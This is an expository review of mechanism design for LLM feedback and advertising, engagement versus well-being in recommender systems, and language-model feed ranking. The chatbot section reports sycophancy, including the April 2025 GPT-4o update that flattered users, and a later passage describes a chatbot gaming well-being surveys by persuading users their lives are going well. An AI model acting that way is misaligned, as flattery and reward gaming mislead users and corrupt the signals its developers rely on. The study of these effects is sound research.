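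Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) reply in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that advertisers can easily manipulate the auction if they can submit false models. An airline could also pay, word by word, for a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii and then lose the auction for the word that names the airline.

Their alternative, MOSAIC, auctions influence over whole replies. It generates several candidate replies, calculates how much each advertiser values each one, and draws one at random. The draw favours replies that have a high total value to advertisers and that a model without advertisements would be likely to write.

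VCG payments make honesty optimal only if the mechanism finds the best possible outcome. MOSAIC can't use them because no computer can search all possible replies. If the search misses a good reply when reports are honest, an advertiser may gain by sending a false report that leads the search to that reply. Soumalias and colleagues use a different payment formula, based on work by the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, which makes honesty optimal even with only a few candidate replies. An advertiser may still lose money on a particular reply, although advertisers gained on average in the experiments.

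The user makes no bid in these auctions. MOSAIC represents her interests only by favouring replies close to the ordinary model's, with a weight that the platform chooses. An auction can therefore get honest reports from advertisers and still serve users badly. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) tries to limit this harm by counting ordinary content in the welfare calculation and setting a minimum price that admits only advertisements that increase total welfare. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) moves the auction inside the model, where advertisers bid to strengthen certain internal activations instead of changing the text directly.

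### Truthful feedback without payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications, so they look for a method that doesn't use them. In their model, the value each labeller places on an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features. The developer estimates each labeller's weights and wants the policy with the highest average value.

They first show that existing methods of this kind reward lying. Suppose one labeller values only detail and another only warmth. Answer *a* scores 0.5 on both features, and answer *b* scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The total value is 1 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so *a* wins, and the first labeller gets 0.5. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the reported total for *a* falls to 0.5 while the total for *b* stays at 0.75. Answer *b* then wins, and she gets 0.75. In a more extreme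 example, a single liar among any number of honest labellers reduces the average value from nearly the highest possible to almost nothing.

However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one where labellers can't gain by lying, achieves in the worst case at most 1/*k* of the best possible average value, where *k* is the number of labellers. The proof treats answers as candidates in an election and applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. Suppose the method always follows labeller 1, who values one answer at 1 and a second at just under 1. The other labellers value the first answer at almost 0 and the second at 1. The method picks the first answer, which has a total value of about 1, although the second has a total value of nearly *k*. With ten labellers, this choice loses about 90% of the possible value. More data doesn't help, and neither does randomizing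 the method.

The solution is again to restrict the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the labellers' weights for each feature. Suppose five labellers give warmth weights of −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4. Both the average and the median are 1, so the developer makes the answers as warm as possible. If the first labeller claims −50, the average drops to −8.6, which would make the answers cold, but the median is still 1. The developer knows the weights only approximately, so the method uses a range of plausible weights for each labeller and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those ranges.

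With finite data, a labeller may still gain a little by lying, but the upper limit on this gain halves each time the number of comparisons per labeller quadruples. The guarantee requires that those comparisons cover everything a policy might do and that the developer can adjust every feature independently. Real features often conflict, as detail and brevity do, and a labeller might then misreport her view of one to get more of the other.

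The method's other guarantee is that its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. This relies on the median approaching the average, which happens when opinions are spread symmetrically around the average but not when they are lopsided. If 60% of labellers give warmth a weight of 1 and 40% give it −10, the median stays at 1 and the average at −3.4 however many labellers join. The developer then makes the answers warm, although the people who dislike warmth lose far more than the others gain.

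Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences and treat a model's work as a long series of choices between two options. Voting on each choice separately is strategyproof, and so is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each choice and does what she wants. They prove that a single model can match or closely approach random dictatorship's average effect on everyone.

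Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people feel. If nine people slightly prefer an option that would badly hurt the tenth, the method picks that option nine times out of ten. In the worst case, the welfare loss has no limit. In data on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited because such extreme conflicts did not arise.

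Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF on pooled labels is strategyproof if labellers always pick the answer they prefer and the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. This is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' result, which describes a different system. In theirs, the developer estimates how strongly each labeller feels and picks the policy with the highest total, so labellers gain by exaggerating. In the system that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, each labeller only votes for one side of each choice, and the model picks each side about as often as labellers did. Labellers again have an incentive to lie when developers train a model to seek the highest-scoring of many answers. In the colour example, the people who prefer blue could exploit this.

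### How much labellers lie

Whether strategic lying is a problem in practice depends on who gives the feedback. A paid worker who is one of hundreds of labellers and will never use the model gains little from lying strategically and more from finishing quickly. A company that will depend on the model has a stronger motive to lie, as does an organised group of users who want the model to share their politics.

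The experiments described here can't show how often people act on such motives. Sun and colleagues simulated their groups, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices people had already made for other studies. One could test this directly by telling some labellers that their answers will shape a model they care about, and comparing their labels with those of people who have no stake.

Labels can be misleading even when nobody has a motive to lie. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that labellers' inconsistency systematically pushed results in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a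 100-point scale. Strategyproof mechanisms remove the reason to lie, but they don't help when labellers have no opinion to report.

VCG payments look feasible for companies that already share the cost of a model, but barely feasible for public feedback. Few people would pay to rate a chatbot's answer, those who did would mostly be people with money and strong views, and people could use fake accounts to get around the charges. To calculate each charge, a developer would also have to work out how the model would have turned out without that user, and there may be millions of users.

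Developers could pay labellers for honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods that do this when nobody can check the truth, such as the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each labeller gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted earn a bonus. If 40% of labellers call a reply harmful when the typical prediction was 30%, those who called it harmful are paid extra. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and so expect it to be more common than others predict. But a labeller who has more to gain from steering the model than from the bonus may still lie.

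Zhang and colleagues want to use incentives on AI systems as well as people. In their example, two AI agents each want as much of a cake as possible, but the user wants an equal split. If one agent cuts the cake and the other chooses first, the first gets the most by cutting it in half, even though neither agent's goal has changed. This gives developers another option when they can't retrain a system to share their goals, but somebody still has to stop the agents from taking the whole cake.

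Zhang and colleagues offer only preliminary ideas for putting this into practice, one of which is to have software search for suitable rules. An and Du describe a weakness of such searches. A common training method looks for the most profitable lie under the current rules, then adjusts the rules to make that lie less profitable. If it misses a more profitable lie, the rules seem to encourage truthfulness during training, but a participant who searches harder can find that lie and profit from it.

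## Measuring users' well-being instead of their engagement

Users' feedback can be honest and still fail to measure their well-being. If someone watches ten videos in a row and then wishes she had gone to bed, the recommender system has ten honest signals of her engagement but little evidence of whether the videos did her any good.

Most large platforms rank content by engagement signals. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, including replies, retweets and lingering for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A platform that wants to serve its users' welfare instead has to decide what to measure.

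### Three measures of welfare

Economists usually measure welfare in money. They ask for the most someone would pay to keep a service, or the least she would accept to give it up. To get an honest answer to the second question, a researcher can ask for her price and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she gives up the service and receives the offer. Suppose the least she would accept is $50. Claiming $80 can't raise the offer and only makes her miss offers between $50 and $80 that she would have liked.

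Psychologists ask people how they feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, for example, has five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Another approach is to ask users for a considered judgement about the service itself, such as whether they want to see more posts like this one or how much time they would like to spend on the app.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same person. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The researchers then paid a random subset of the 61% who asked for less than $102 to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of that group.

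People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent part of it with friends and family and part watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their scores on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They had demanded a substantial payment to leave, even though leaving made them feel slightly better.

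Both answers could be right, since someone may value keeping up with her cousins even if it does nothing for her mood. But after the experiment, the people who had left Facebook used it over a fifth less than the others and asked for less money to leave again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual monetary measures may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. Habit may have inflated the amount people first asked for, or they may have wrongly predicted what a month without Facebook would be like.

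The well-being result has weaknesses too. Participants knew whether they had left Facebook, which may have affected their answers, and the month before an election is an unusual time to leave. The experiment also excluded people who asked for more than $102 to leave Facebook, who may benefit most from it.

### Paying for everyone to leave

Someone who quits Facebook while her friends stay loses touch with them, which is a different loss from the one she would suffer if Facebook closed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this difference for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. They then asked how the student valued a deactivation that covered the other students too.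 Real payments depended on the answers.

In the 2023 working paper, which had over 1,000 participants, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. About 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

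The two TikTok figures are consistent. Compared with a month in which nobody uses TikTok, a month in which everyone uses it is worth −$28 to the average user, and a month in which everyone but her uses it is worth −$87. Quitting on her own would therefore cost her $59, so she stays. The standard measure counts that $59 as a benefit of TikTok, although it is the value of avoiding a harm that TikTok creates.

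A platform can't find this problem by studying users one at a time. An A/B test shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Someone who gets less of the app still has friends who use it as before, so she may well look worse off. The experiments covered students over short periods, and people who use Instagram to run a shop might answer differently, but these students would have paid to get rid of something they used every day.

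### When longer sessions mean less welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform that cares only about its users can harm them by maximising engagement. They compare such a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, without knowing whether the guest loves crisps or was hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

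Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. Her reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item while she is still interested. After each item, she remains interested with probability *q*. Each item has a probability *p* of hooking her impulsive side, in which case she watches the next one whether she wants to or not. They call *p* the content's moreishness. Spending the time each item takes on something else would have been worth *W* to her.

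The number of items she wants is, on average, A = 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). After that, her impulsive side may keep her watching. It gets her through one unwanted item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to B = *p*/(1 − *p*) items. She gains *v* − *W* on each item she wants and loses *W* on each of the others:

welfare = A(*v* − *W*) − B*W* = A*v* − (A + B)*W*

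The session's length is A + B, so a longer session lowers her welfare whenever the total value she gets, A*v*, rises by less than *W* for each extra item. The table gives an example with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | Items she wants | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *p* = 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| *p* = 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| *p* = 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
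| *p* = 0, but interesting for longer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, so a platform that sees only session length can't tell the best feed in the table from the worst. If it raises *p* to lengthen sessions, engagement grows steadily until *p* reaches 5/6. Above that, her reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, expects visiting to leave her worse off. She quits, and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this explains why the people who delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

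Moreish content can be good for the user, because gripping videos may also be better ones. If *v* equals 2 + 0.8*p*, her welfare rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 1/2, then falls to zero at about *p* = 0.9, where sessions are longest. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to *p* = 1/2.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer but gives her less per item, like a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. To see why, suppose the most engaging content is no more moreish than the best. Its longer sessions must then come from items she wants. If each item were worth at least as much to her, she would be better off with the longer sessions, so each must be worth less.

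A platform can use surveys to find out which kind of content it has. If users are happier after longer sessions, it can trust its engagement data more. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. The platform could also ask how long people wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. Minimising the difference would be a poor objective, however, because the difference is zero for a user who never opens the app.

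The model assumes that a user's real preferences are those of her reflective side, and that this side correctly predicts how a visit will go. The second assumption limits the harm in the model, because a user who sees that an app makes her worse off will leave. But a user who misjudges an app can keep visiting even though it makes her worse off, and the Facebook users whose price fell after a month away may have made this mistake.

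### What happened when the ranking changed

Facebook tried to move away from engagement in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research that linked talking with friends to better well-being and passive scrolling to worse. He said the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" and that he expected people to spend less time on the site.

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal used leaked internal documents to report how Facebook measured these interactions. A post got one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment, with more for interactions between people who were close. But people also write long comments when they are furious. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage, and some European parties told the company that they now posted more negative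 material because it did better. This was an example of Goodhart's law, in a measure that Facebook had introduced to benefit its users.

Staff proposed removing the boost for posts that were likely to be reshared many times. Facebook removed it for civic and health topics, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook answered the criticism by saying that people find ways to exploit any such formula and that it had a team working on the problem. Readers of the leaked documents can't separate the effect of the formula from that of everything else that changed on Facebook in those years.

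Milli and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension recorded the first ten posts the engagement algorithm would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each. The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one.

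| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The algorithm gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted overall, but its political posts were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and readers wanted them less. Readers felt more anger, sadness and anxiety with the engagement timeline, but also more happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less upset.

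They then simulated a timeline based on what users said they wanted. Each user had seen roughly twenty posts and answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether she wanted to see more like each one. The new timeline contained the ten posts with the best answers. These posts were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement timeline.

However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side. The new ranking also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Readers' considered judgement included a preference for hearing from their own side, which engagement ranking had satisfied less well.

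This side effect may be avoidable. Using hostility to break ties between equally wanted posts greatly reduced hostile content without adding posts from the reader's own side. The simulation had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so few of them may have been civil posts by opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. And the study was a single snapshot, so it can't show how people would change what they post once a new ranking rewarded different things, and that kind of change is what went wrong at Facebook.

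### Chatbots that flatter

Chatbot developers also collect ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophancy is agreement or endorsement that the evidence doesn't justify. A chatbot can sympathise with a user who is angry at her sister without telling her that she is right to cut off contact, but training based on approval may reward both responses equally.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that something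 was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a less agreeable model. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. These ratings probably described users' reactions accurately, but a developer who trained on them would have chosen the model that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

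Controlled trials of longer use have had mixed results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People assigned to talk about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less.

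The last finding is a correlation, since people chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots make people lonely.

*People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compared people who talked with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships with people who talked with it about their hobbies. Over 2,000 people in Britain took part, each in a 20-minute conversation. About three-quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, well-being was no higher among the people who received advice than among those who had talked about hobbies.

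### Training for the long run

Two papers from 2026 propose changing what developers train for. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for relying on immediate preferences while neglecting consequences that build up over time. They warn against repeating a mistake made with recommender systems. When platforms realised that clicks were a poor target, many switched to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which users who are dependent on an app also do.

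Denton and colleagues also think that satisfaction is too narrow a measure. They list four aspects of well-being: thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. A year-long study of cancer specialists, for example, found that AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Measuring satisfaction could miss this loss, because a specialist might be content throughout.

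Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. If it disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why in terms of her own goals, and she could overrule it. The researchers would keep ordinary preference training for coding or summarising.

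To measure results, Anderson and colleagues suggest contacting willing users days or weeks later and using established questionnaires. One is the PERMA Profiler, named after five parts of a good life: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. (Engagement here means being absorbed in what one is doing, not clicks.) The researchers would first use such follow-ups only to evaluate models, and would train on them only after validating them for that purpose.

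Training on delayed outcomes is hard because a developer has to work out which of hundreds of replies made a difference. Suppose a user keeps asking whether a man who rarely answers her messages is still interested. "He's probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Repeated for weeks, it may keep her from facing the situation, yet no rating of a single reply would penalise it. Anderson and colleagues describe three possible training signals, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

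- Raters can score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see the other person's view. Researchers would still have to show that these features lead to better outcomes.
- Developers can train a second model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and reward replies that improve the prediction.
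- They can compare whole conversations and prefer those that people regret less afterwards. This avoids judging individual replies but requires waiting for the outcomes.

Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot trained in any of these ways improves people's lives. The proposal has an advantage over ordinary ratings, because a user who picks the coach mode in advance is more likely to be choosing with what Kleinberg and colleagues would call her reflective side. But the people whom flattery harms most may never switch that mode on.

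### From one user's well-being to a welfare function

A platform with a good measure of each person's well-being still has to decide how much each person counts. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, propose that developers of any system that affects people write this down as

welfare = average over users of (weight × utility)

where a user's utility depends on the system's whole pattern of decisions, and a "social planner", someone who speaks for society's preferences, chooses the weights.

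They argue that ordinary machine learning already uses an unstated welfare function. Maximising accuracy amounts to giving each user a utility of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and weighting all users equally. Suppose one symptom checker is right for 95% of the majority and 55% of a minority that makes up a tenth of users, and another is right for 90% of both groups. The first is more accurate overall, at 91% against 90%, but the second is better if the planner gives each minority user more than about 1.3 times the weight of a majority user.

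Optimizing a news feed for engagement implicitly equates each user's utility with her time on the app and gives every hour the same weight, so someone who scrolls for six hours a day counts six times as much as someone who scrolls for one. Few people would defend weighting users' interests this way.

Rosenfeld and Xu also want developers to account for what people want, what they know and how they act on both. In their main example, a school uses a model to predict which students would pass an exam with extra help. Some of the selected students may not turn up, others may learn to look like good candidates, and passing may matter much more to one student than to another. Rosenfeld and Xu note that research on language models has mostly overlooked such choices, including users' decisions about which model to use.

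Because utility depends on everything the system does, the framework can represent the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found. A planner could compare a world with TikTok to one without it. But the framework doesn't specify how to measure utility, and the result can depend on the measure. TikTok raises welfare by $59 per user if the measure is the price users put on leaving by themselves, but lowers it by $28 if the measure is the price they put on everyone leaving.

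Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar idea to suggestions about where to go. Their system recommends a place only if the user is likely enough to be better off after accounting for the trip. Suppose a restaurant across town has a 60% chance of giving a user 10 units of utility and a 40% chance of giving her 2, and travelling there takes away 4. She gains 2.8 on average, but there is a 40% chance that she ends up worse off. If the system requires an 80% chance of a good outcome, it suggests somewhere closer or nothing. They tested the approach on simulated travellers, whose utilities, unlike those of real users, could be observed directly.

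### Objections to well-being as a target

The most common objection is paternalism. If a company trains a chatbot to do what is good for people instead of what they ask for, the company has to decide what is good for them. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that people and cultures have different standards of well-being. Discomfort can also be part of a good life, as when an athlete trains to exhaustion, so a system that tried to keep everyone cheerful would serve some people badly.

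Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want independent checks on those too. Their case is stronger because engagement ranking isn't neutral either, since it already favours a user's impulses over her plans. The reply works less well for a social network, where a user can't escape a trap by changing her own settings if the trap depends on what everyone else does.

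Another objection is that well-being changes slowly and for many reasons, so the effect of a chatbot or feed will be lost in noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook, 0.09 standard deviations, a study needs about 1,900 people in each of two groups. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage this when choosing between two versions of a model, but the method is far too slow for scoring each of the millions of replies that a model produces in training. Following people's lives for months also raises privacy concerns because it requires sensitive data, and Anderson and colleagues accept that any follow-up should be voluntary and minimal. They add that the alternative is to go on optimising for engagement, which also affects people's lives in the long run, without anyone checking how.

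Users and companies can also game surveys. Users who want more of their favourite content may exaggerate how much good it does them, and a company may send its questionnaire only after pleasant sessions. Scores can also improve without anyone cheating. If 60 users rate their lives at 8 and 40 rate them at 4, the average is 6.4. If half of the unhappy users leave, it rises to 7, although nobody is better off. The most serious risk comes from training a chatbot on the answers, because it can get a good answer three weeks later by persuading the user that her life is going well.

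Developers can reduce these risks by choosing respondents at random, following up with users who leave, and keeping some questions out of training. Using surveys as Kleinberg and colleagues do offers more protection than training on the answers directly. In their approach, the platform asks a small sample of users whether longer sessions leave them better off, and uses the answers to decide how much to trust its engagement data. Since the survey answers aren't used to reward individual replies or posts, the system has much less opportunity to learn how to influence them.

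## Social-science scales as objectives for ranking social media feeds

A platform can survey a few thousand users about their well-being or their politics, but its ranking algorithm has to score every new post before most people have seen it. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, use a language model to bridge this gap. Their method, which they call a societal objective function, has four steps:

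1. Choose a construct that social scientists have already defined and tested in surveys.
2. Write a codebook, a set of rules for rating posts on that construct, and check that people who apply it agree with one another.
3. Give the same rules to a language model and compare its ratings with theirs.
4. Rank posts by their ratings, and test whether people who use the new feed change in the intended way.

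### Scoring a post for antidemocratic attitudes

Jia and colleagues took their eight-component construct from a study of 32,059 people, in which Jan Voelkel and other social scientists tested 25 ways to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes. In the study's survey, people answered questions about themselves, such as how warmly they felt towards the other party, or whether their own party should reject the results of elections it loses. Jia and colleagues instead rate how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Each rating runs from 1 (no sign) to 3 (strong signs), so the total lies between 8 and 24.

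A hypothetical post might read, "The lying crooks in the other party are DESTROYING this country. If they win in November, we must not accept the result."

| Component | What it means | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | 3 | Name-calling and exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Giving up democratic principles to help one's party | 3 | Rejects an election result, with name-calling and exaggeration |
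| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other side | 2 | Name-calling and exaggeration, but no support for violence |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Overlooking undemocratic practices to elect one's own side | 1 | Supports no candidate |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party | 3 | Name-calling and exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 3 | Name-calling and exaggeration |
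| Social distance | Avoiding contact with the other party's supporters | 2 | Hostile and exaggerated, but mentions no damaging event such as a mass shooting |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Doubting facts that favour the other side | 3 | One-sided and exaggerated |

The total is 20. The ratings for undemocratic candidates and social distance are the nearest fit, because the written rules don't cover this exact mix of features. A feed that ranks by this score would put the post near the bottom.

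### Three studies with a mock feed

Two of the researchers rated 405 political posts from Facebook by hand. Their totals agreed closely, at 0.895 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. In March 2023, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans took part in an experiment using these posts. Most of them read 60 posts on a mock social network, which took about seven minutes on average, and then rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table compares average animosity in each group with the average for people whose feed put the most popular posts first.

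| What people saw | Difference in animosity, in degrees |
|---|---|
| No feed at all | −8.1 |
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| High-scoring posts replaced with others | −4.5 |
| High-scoring posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| A balance of left and right | −1.0 (not significant) |

Moving or replacing the high-scoring posts reduced animosity, but so did showing the newest posts first, which needs no language model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that platforms may want to keep control of their rankings, and that the language-model method lets them do so while still reducing animosity.

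People rated the engagement feed 4.5 out of 7 on average, the feed with high-scoring posts at the bottom 4.8, and the one with replacements 5.2. They spent about as long on the reordered feed as on the engagement feed. Warnings worked less well, and people who saw them were more likely to feel that the platform threatened free speech. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices.

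The second study tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace the human raters. On 200 posts not used to develop the instructions, GPT-4's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals. Agreement was high for partisan animosity, at 0.81, but slightly worse than chance for support for undemocratic practices. The researchers had given 99% of the posts the lowest rating on that component, so GPT-4's errors there hardly affected the overall ranking. With so few posts rated higher, the test couldn't show whether GPT-4 recognises posts that attack elections or courts.

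In the third study, 558 new participants used one of three feeds. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the feed based on the researchers' ratings and 69.3 with the feed based on GPT-4's. GPT-4's ratings therefore worked about as well as the researchers'.

### Reordering real feeds on X

A seven-minute session of only political posts is a poor approximation of ordinary social media use. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, November 2025) tested the idea on people's own feeds. The experiment did not require X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and reordered it before they saw it.

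The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election. A language model checked each political post for the eight components and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. In one experiment, participants had an unchanged feed for three days, then a week in which flagged posts were moved far down the feed. During that week, they saw 91% fewer flagged posts than a control group. A separate experiment inserted extra flagged posts, and participants saw 23% more of them.

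*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the preprint of the study, reports that the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 4.1. Those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than their control group, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.8. The researchers found no sign that the effects differed between Democrats and Republicans.

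Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of these effects to about three years of the long-term decline in Americans' feelings towards the other party, which implies a decline of roughly 0.7 degrees a year. The comparison conveys the size of a two-degree shift, but this shift may not have lasted much beyond the week, unlike the national trend.

Short surveys inside the feed also asked people to rate their emotions from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer flagged posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness, while those who saw more flagged posts reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness. Calm and excitement didn't change. By the final survey, the effects on emotions were no longer significant.

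According to the preprint, neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how many posts they liked or shared. But these measurements were imprecise. People who saw fewer flagged posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed and shared 0.46%, compared with 4.96% and 0.74% in the control group. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance in a study of a few hundred people per group, but they would matter to a platform if they were real.

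### Letting users set the weights

The researchers chose a single construct, antidemocratic attitudes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a general list of values and lets users decide which to promote. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the list from surveys in many countries. Its current version has 19 values arranged in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Caring for others, for example, lies opposite achievement and power.

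GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a typical human rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value.

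Suppose a user weights caring at 1, achievement at 0.5, power at −1 and the rest at 0. A nurse's post thanking her team is rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, so it scores 5 + 1 = 6. An executive's post about winning a takeover battle is rated 6 for achievement and 4 for power, so it scores 3 − 4 = −1. The nurse's post ranks first even though the user likes to read about achievement and the executive's post is rated higher for it.

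Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell a feed ranked this way from X's own ranking of posts from the same pool. When the new feed promoted one value that mattered to them, participants identified it 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and about 62% if they had moved more.

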